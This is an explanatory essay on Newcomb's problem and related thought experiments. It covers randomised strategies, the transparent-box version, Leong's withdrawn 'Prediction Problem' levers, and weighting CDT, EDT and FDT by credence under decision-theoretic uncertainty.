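A reader of the original post passed on a friend's plan for beating Newcomb's problem. You commit to rolling dice once you receive the boxes, and taking one box with 51% probability and both with 49%. The friend reasoned that the predictor would see you were more likely to take one box, and would put in the million.

If the predictor goes only by your likelier act, the opaque box is always full. You get $1,000,000 on 51% of rolls and $1,001,000 on the rest, an average of $1,000,490. But if the predictor foresees how the dice will land, it fills the box only when you are going to take that box alone. You then average

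0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $510,490.

Leong agreed that the plan works against a predictor that always predicts the act you are more likely to choose, but warned that you would be risking $1 million to gain $1,000. The average gain is $490, so a 0.049% chance of finding the box empty would cancel it.

He also assumed that the predictor, Alpha, could foresee any source of randomness available to you. He imagined someone who usually follows the timeless approach but has a one-in-ten chance of being in a mood to do the opposite. In that mood, the person feels strongly that they are exercising free will, but the mood was already determined and Alpha took it into account.

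The same dice don't help with the levers. If Alpha bases its prediction only on your more likely act, you get $1,000,000 whichever lever you pull, so the 49% chance of pulling right adds nothing. If Alpha foresees the roll, you again average $510,490. The Prediction Problem therefore removes the incentive to seem likely to do one thing and then do the other.

### A box you can see into

The case for precommitment is harder to accept in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where you can see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If you do see the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since you know that this gets you $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. UDT recommends taking only the million. When Schwarz taught the original problem, many of his one-boxing students came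 to agree that their reasoning also supported one-boxing in the transparent version, so they weren't following EDT.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If you commit before the prediction to taking only the million when you see it, your expected winnings rise from about $11,000 to $990,010. To act as if you had made that commitment, you have to both choose a rule instead of a single act and stop updating on what you see.

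Leong reached something similar in 2019 by a different route. If the predictor is perfect and you see the million, you can infer that you will take one box. Only one alternative is consistent with what you know, so there is nothing to compare. Leong proposed erasing some of this information to get a real decision problem. You forget that the box is full, along with anything else that reveals your choice. Two consistent cases remain:

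- You see a full box, take it alone and get $1,000,000.
- You see an empty box, take both and get $1,000.

One-boxing is better in this comparison, but you have to care about what you end up with in either case, not only about the version of you looking at a million dollars. Leong also noticed that the predictor has to work out how a two-boxer would respond to a full box, which a two-boxer never sees. His solution was to have the predictor simulate the agent's response to an *input* that describes a full box.

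If more choices follow, you have to erase information about those too. In Leong's example, one-boxers later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. Taking one box no longer determines what you receive, so he compares policies that cover every choice. The best one-boxing policy earns $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy earns $10,001,000, so you should take both boxes.

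Leong's approach is very close to updateless decision theory (UDT), which also compares policies without updating on the full box. The two can differ if the predictor is fallible. With a 99% accurate predictor, you could see the million and still take both boxes, so both choices are consistent with what you see. Leong's 2019 rule calls for erasure only when just one choice is consistent. Taken literally, it would have you take both boxes because that is the better of the two choices, while UDT would still have you take one.

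Discussing Leong's proposal, one commenter argued that it makes sense to consider acts that would make your situation impossible. For example, if a predictor serves you only meals it foresees you eating, you should be someone who would refuse a meal you dislike, because then you will never be served it. Leong replied that if impossible acts count, we need some way of deciding which ones to include. The commenter answered that a decision procedure already comes with a list of possible outputs, and that Leong's proposal did far too little to specify what to forget. Leong admitted that the proposal was preliminary, but thought that consistent alternatives would be easier to justify than impossible ones.

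Ignoring what you see can also be dangerous. Schmied adapts a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill in which you see a bomb in the left box and a harmless but messy glitter bomb in the right. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there only if it expected you to choose the right box. Someone with a policy of choosing the left box almost always finds it empty and avoids the mess, so FDT recommends the left box even though you can see that you will burn to death.

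*FDT only applies to embedded agents* replies that you might be the predictor's simulation, much as Neal did for Newcomb's problem. That possibility would give you a reason to choose the left box without forgetting the bomb. The same idea could replace erasure in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. But Leong had pointed out that a predictor might work out your choice by high-level reasoning, without fully simulating you.

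By 2021 Leong had given up the erasure model. In *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation*, he called the 2019 post somewhat outdated and said he no longer endorsed its account of counterfactuals, though he still found some of its ideas about Newcomb-like problems interesting.

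## Why Leong withdrew the argument, and what uncertainty between theories adds

Leong had also given up the main claim he made for the levers. In March 2021, in a list of links at the end of *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he wrote that he was "kind of embarrassed" by the Prediction Problem. He no longer thought it had any bearing on which decision theory is best, but he still found it useful as an intuition pump (a thought experiment meant to prompt a particular intuition) for taking account of uncertainty about which theory is right. He says the same in an undated update at the top of the original post. The update links to the 2021 post, so he must have added it then or later.

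Neither note gives much reasoning, so the following is a reconstruction of why Leong might have changed his mind and what use the argument still has.

### Why the levers can't refute CDT

A thought experiment counts against a theory if the theory gives clearly bad advice in it. One-boxers think Newcomb's problem is such a case for CDT, which requires two-boxing even though two-boxers nearly always get only $1,000. But in the Prediction Problem, CDT permits pulling either lever, so if someone pulls right and gets $1,000, the theory didn't require that choice.

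A critic could still complain that CDT ought to forbid the right lever, but would then need to show why you *must* pull left. The only thing in favour of pulling left is what it indicates about Alpha's prediction, and followers of CDT deny that such evidence is a reason to act. Leong's 2018 argument that only consistent alternatives count was meant to persuade them, but if it works, it works just as well for the boxes, so the levers add no further evidence against CDT.

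Followers of CDT can also explain why the left lever seems so attractive. As *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* recounts, the philosopher James Joyce distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness" (how good the news of it would be) from its "efficacy" (what it brings about). He thinks people feel torn in Newcomb's problem because the two favor different choices, and that they should always choose by efficacy. With the levers, pulling left would be better news, but efficacy favors neither lever. A follower of CDT can therefore hope she pulls left, and be delighted when she does, without thinking she had any reason to choose it.

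Another explanation is that the left lever "may have an upside" and has no downside, a shortcut Leong dismissed in 2018. This is close to the use he later kept for the argument, since the left lever is the safer choice if you believe CDT but suspect you might be wrong.

### Weighting each theory by your credence

Philosophers call doubt about which theory of choice is correct *decision-theoretic uncertainty*. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that when so many well-informed people disagree, even someone who favours CDT should give EDT some credence, or degree of belief. One way to act on such doubts is to work out each act's value according to each theory, multiply it by your credence in that theory, and add up the results for each act. William MacAskill calls this method Meta Decision Theory.

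Let r be your credence in EDT or FDT, and suppose that the rest of your credence is in CDT. As before, a and b are the chances that Alpha predicted left given that you pull left and given that you pull right. EDT and FDT value the left lever (a − b) × $999,000 above the right, and CDT values them equally. The left lever's overall advantage is therefore

r × (a − b) × $999,000 + (1 − r) × $0 = r × (a − b) × $999,000.

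If a is greater than b, any r above zero makes left the better choice. With a perfect Alpha, someone who is 99% sure of CDT should value the left lever at $9,990 more than the right. If r is one in a million, the advantage is only about $1, but left is still the better choice because pulling it costs nothing.

If pulling the left lever costs $1,000, CDT values the right lever $1,000 above the left. With a perfect Alpha, EDT and FDT still value the left lever $998,000 above the right. The left lever is better overall when r × $998,000 is greater than (1 − r) × $1,000, which means that r must exceed 1,000/999,000, or about 0.1%. Larger charges require more credence:

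| Charge for pulling left | CDT prefers | EDT and FDT prefer | Credence in EDT or FDT needed to pull left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Neither | Left, by $999,000 | Anything above zero |
| **$1,000** | Right, by $1,000 | Left, by $998,000 | About 0.1% |
| **$100,000** | Right, by $100,000 | Left, by $899,000 | About 10% |
| **$500,000** | Right, by $500,000 | Left, by $499,000 | About 50% |

Once there is a charge, Alpha also has to be reasonably accurate. If Alpha is right only 50.01% of the time, any credence in EDT is still enough to decide the choice when there is no charge, but with a charge of $1,000, even someone certain of EDT should pull right.

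### When you need to compare the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case called Empty Box, which is closely related to the levers. It is Newcomb's problem with nothing in the second box and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing and two-boxing are equally good according to CDT, while one-boxing is worth $980,000 more according to EDT. They argue that someone with 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT should clearly take one box, because doing so is no worse than two-boxing if CDT is right and much better if EDT is right.

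They also describe the reverse case, Almost Equal Amounts, in which one box is sure to contain $980,000 and the other contains either $1 million or nothing. EDT is indifferent, because both choices have an expected value of $990,000, while CDT values two-boxing $980,000 higher. Even someone 90% sure of EDT should therefore take both boxes. This supports Leong's retraction, because if the levers showed that CDT is wrong for failing to require the attractive choice, Almost Equal Amounts would show that EDT is wrong for the same reason.

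In each of these cases, one choice is better according to one theory and just as good according to the other. You can therefore choose without deciding how much a dollar at stake under CDT matters compared with a dollar at stake under EDT, because there is money at stake under only one of them.

When there is a charge for the left lever, the theories disagree, so you do need an exchange rate between them. The 0.1% threshold is based on counting a dollar equally under each theory. If a dollar counted a thousand times as much under CDT, the threshold for a $1,000 charge would be about 50%.

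The free case holds only if no theory you take seriously recommends the right lever. If you give some credence to an eccentric theory that does, you again have to compare what is at stake.

### Changing the sums in the boxes

Nozick noticed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that people's choices in Newcomb's problem seem to depend on how much money is in the boxes. According to Slate's summary of his reasoning in *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), even resolute two-boxers will take one box if the visible sum is only $1, and nearly all one-boxers will take both if it is $900,000. He concluded that nobody is completely confident in either argument.

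If you weight the theories by credence and the predictor is perfect, you should take one box when your credence in EDT or FDT is greater than the visible sum divided by $1 million. This threshold is one in a million for $1 and 90% for $900,000. Someone with a credence of 20% would switch from one box to two when the visible sum reached $200,000.

For the usual $1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Two-boxers who follow this rule and value every dollar equally would have to be more than 99.9% sure of CDT. It seems unlikely that so many philosophers are that confident. They more likely answer survey questions about what they would do according to the theory they favour, without hedging.

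The stakes are much more lopsided in MacAskill's High-Stakes Predictor II. In his original version, the opaque box contains a wish that would save a million children, plus a stick of gum, if the predictor expected you to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. The transparent box contains a second such wish without gum. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because you should then expect to save a million lives and get some gum, but only to save a million lives if you take both. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves a million more lives whatever the predictor did. MacAskill thinks you should clearly take both, because far more is at stake according to CDT than according to EDT.

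He also reverses the stakes in High-Stakes Predictor I, where the opaque box may hold the means to save a million lives and the transparent box holds only gum. He would therefore take only the opaque box. MacAskill and colleagues add some experimental evidence from a study they ran with others, in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

People might respond to the stakes for other reasons, though. In High-Stakes Predictor II, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor is almost perfect. If it were wrong once in a million times, one-boxing would save about two fewer lives on average, so EDT would recommend both boxes too. Anyone who can't quite believe the predictor is perfect will therefore take both boxes, even if they have no doubts about EDT.

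Schmidtz and Wright attribute one-boxing to doubt about the causal structure. They compare the predictor to a stage magician, and suggest that with a million dollars at stake, it is hard to take Nozick's word that your choice can't affect the box. This explanation also works for the levers. If you assign probability q to your pull somehow determining the payment, the left lever's expected value under CDT is q × $999,000 higher than the right's. So wanting to pull left may show only that you don't fully trust the story. To use the levers as Leong now suggests, you first have to be convinced that they have no effect.

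According to MacAskill and colleagues, Nozick proposed that CDT and EDT each have genuine force, and that the weights should measure that force rather than your credence in each theory. On that view, you should pull left even if you have no doubts, because the evidence your choice provides is a real reason, though not the only kind.

### What to do and what to believe

In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) mostly asks what would follow if you should hedge between theories, rather than whether you should. One result is that hedging could make sense of intuitions that seem to conflict. In the smoking lesion problem, most people agree with CDT that you should smoke. In the Psychopath Button, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. CDT can recommend pressing it, but most people think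 you shouldn't. MacAskill explains that the stakes for EDT are much higher when the bad news would be that you are about to die.

He also concludes that hedging strengthens the case for CDT. If a small credence in EDT is enough to make one-boxing sensible, the intuition that you should take one box is only weak evidence that EDT is true. This applies even more strongly to the levers, where any credence in EDT, however small, is enough to make pulling left sensible. This seems the best reason for Leong's change of mind. Someone almost certain of CDT should still pull left, so the appeal of the left lever doesn't show that CDT is wrong.

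The 2021 paper uses hedging to support acting on EDT. Suppose you are an altruist, and many people elsewhere reason as you do and face similar choices. Under EDT, your choice is evidence about what all of them will do, so the stakes grow with their number. Under CDT, the stakes stay the same because you don't cause their choices. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. They say the argument also applies to FDT.

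Their main example is a Newcomb problem with one dose of a life-saving cure in the first box and possibly ten in the second. With a 99% accurate predictor, the stakes are 8.8 times higher for EDT than for CDT. If you have only 1% credence in EDT, the stakes for EDT would have to be another 11.25 times higher before you should take one box. About a thousand people in similar situations would raise them that much, even if your one-boxing increased your probability that each of them one-boxes by only 1%.

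If pulling the left lever costs $1,000 and your choice reveals what nine other players will do, the credence needed to justify it falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%, provided you care about their winnings as much as your own. If pulling left is free, the other players don't change what you should do, because any credence was already enough.

### Objections to hedging

MacAskill and colleagues argue that there must be some sense in which you should take your uncertainty between decision theories into account. The opposing view is that you should do what the correct theory recommends, whatever you believe about it, so if CDT is correct, you may pull either lever. In response, they imagine a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. If lives depend on your choice, it seems reckless not to buy it. But according to each theory, buying the book and then following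 its advice is worse than following that advice straight away, so on the opposing view you shouldn't buy it.

This is a good argument when the theories conflict, but you have no reason to buy the book when the levers are free, because you should pull left if EDT is correct and still may if CDT is. If pulling left carried a $1,000 charge, the book could be worth buying, because learning that CDT is correct would save you the charge.

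Another view, called My Favourite Theory, is that you should act on whichever theory you find most likely. A person who favours CDT would then be free to pull right. She could use her second-favourite theory to break ties, which would lead her to pull left, but she would still refuse to pay even a cent to do so.

MacAskill and colleagues admit that they can't rule this view out and that it leads to a regress, which they call a major challenge. If you are unsure whether to hedge, you need a rule for handling that uncertainty, and you may be unsure about that rule too. The regress is less serious when the levers are free. Hedging requires you to pull left and My Favourite Theory at least permits it, so moving up a level gives you no reason to pull right. Once the left lever has a price, the two views can disagree at every level.

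It is also unclear what "should" means here. When discussing moral uncertainty, philosophers can say that morality requires one thing and that rationality, given your doubts, requires another. CDT and EDT are already theories of rationality, so we can't draw that distinction in the same way.

The problem of comparing stakes has a more promising answer. MacAskill and colleagues argue that CDT and EDT differ only in which probabilities they use, and neither sets the value of money or lives, so a dollar should count the same under both. Their argument often ends up recommending EDT, but this common scale doesn't always favour it. In one of their cases, an evil twin makes the same choice as you, for half the money, and uses it to undo your charitable donations. The stakes are $10,000 for CDT and $4,800 for EDT. The common scale seems the natural choice for Leong's payoffs, which are in dollars.

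Someone who is completely certain of CDT is still indifferent between the levers, because her r is zero and so the left lever's advantage is zero. We can tell her that such certainty is unreasonable when so many experts disagree, but the levers give her no new reason to doubt CDT.
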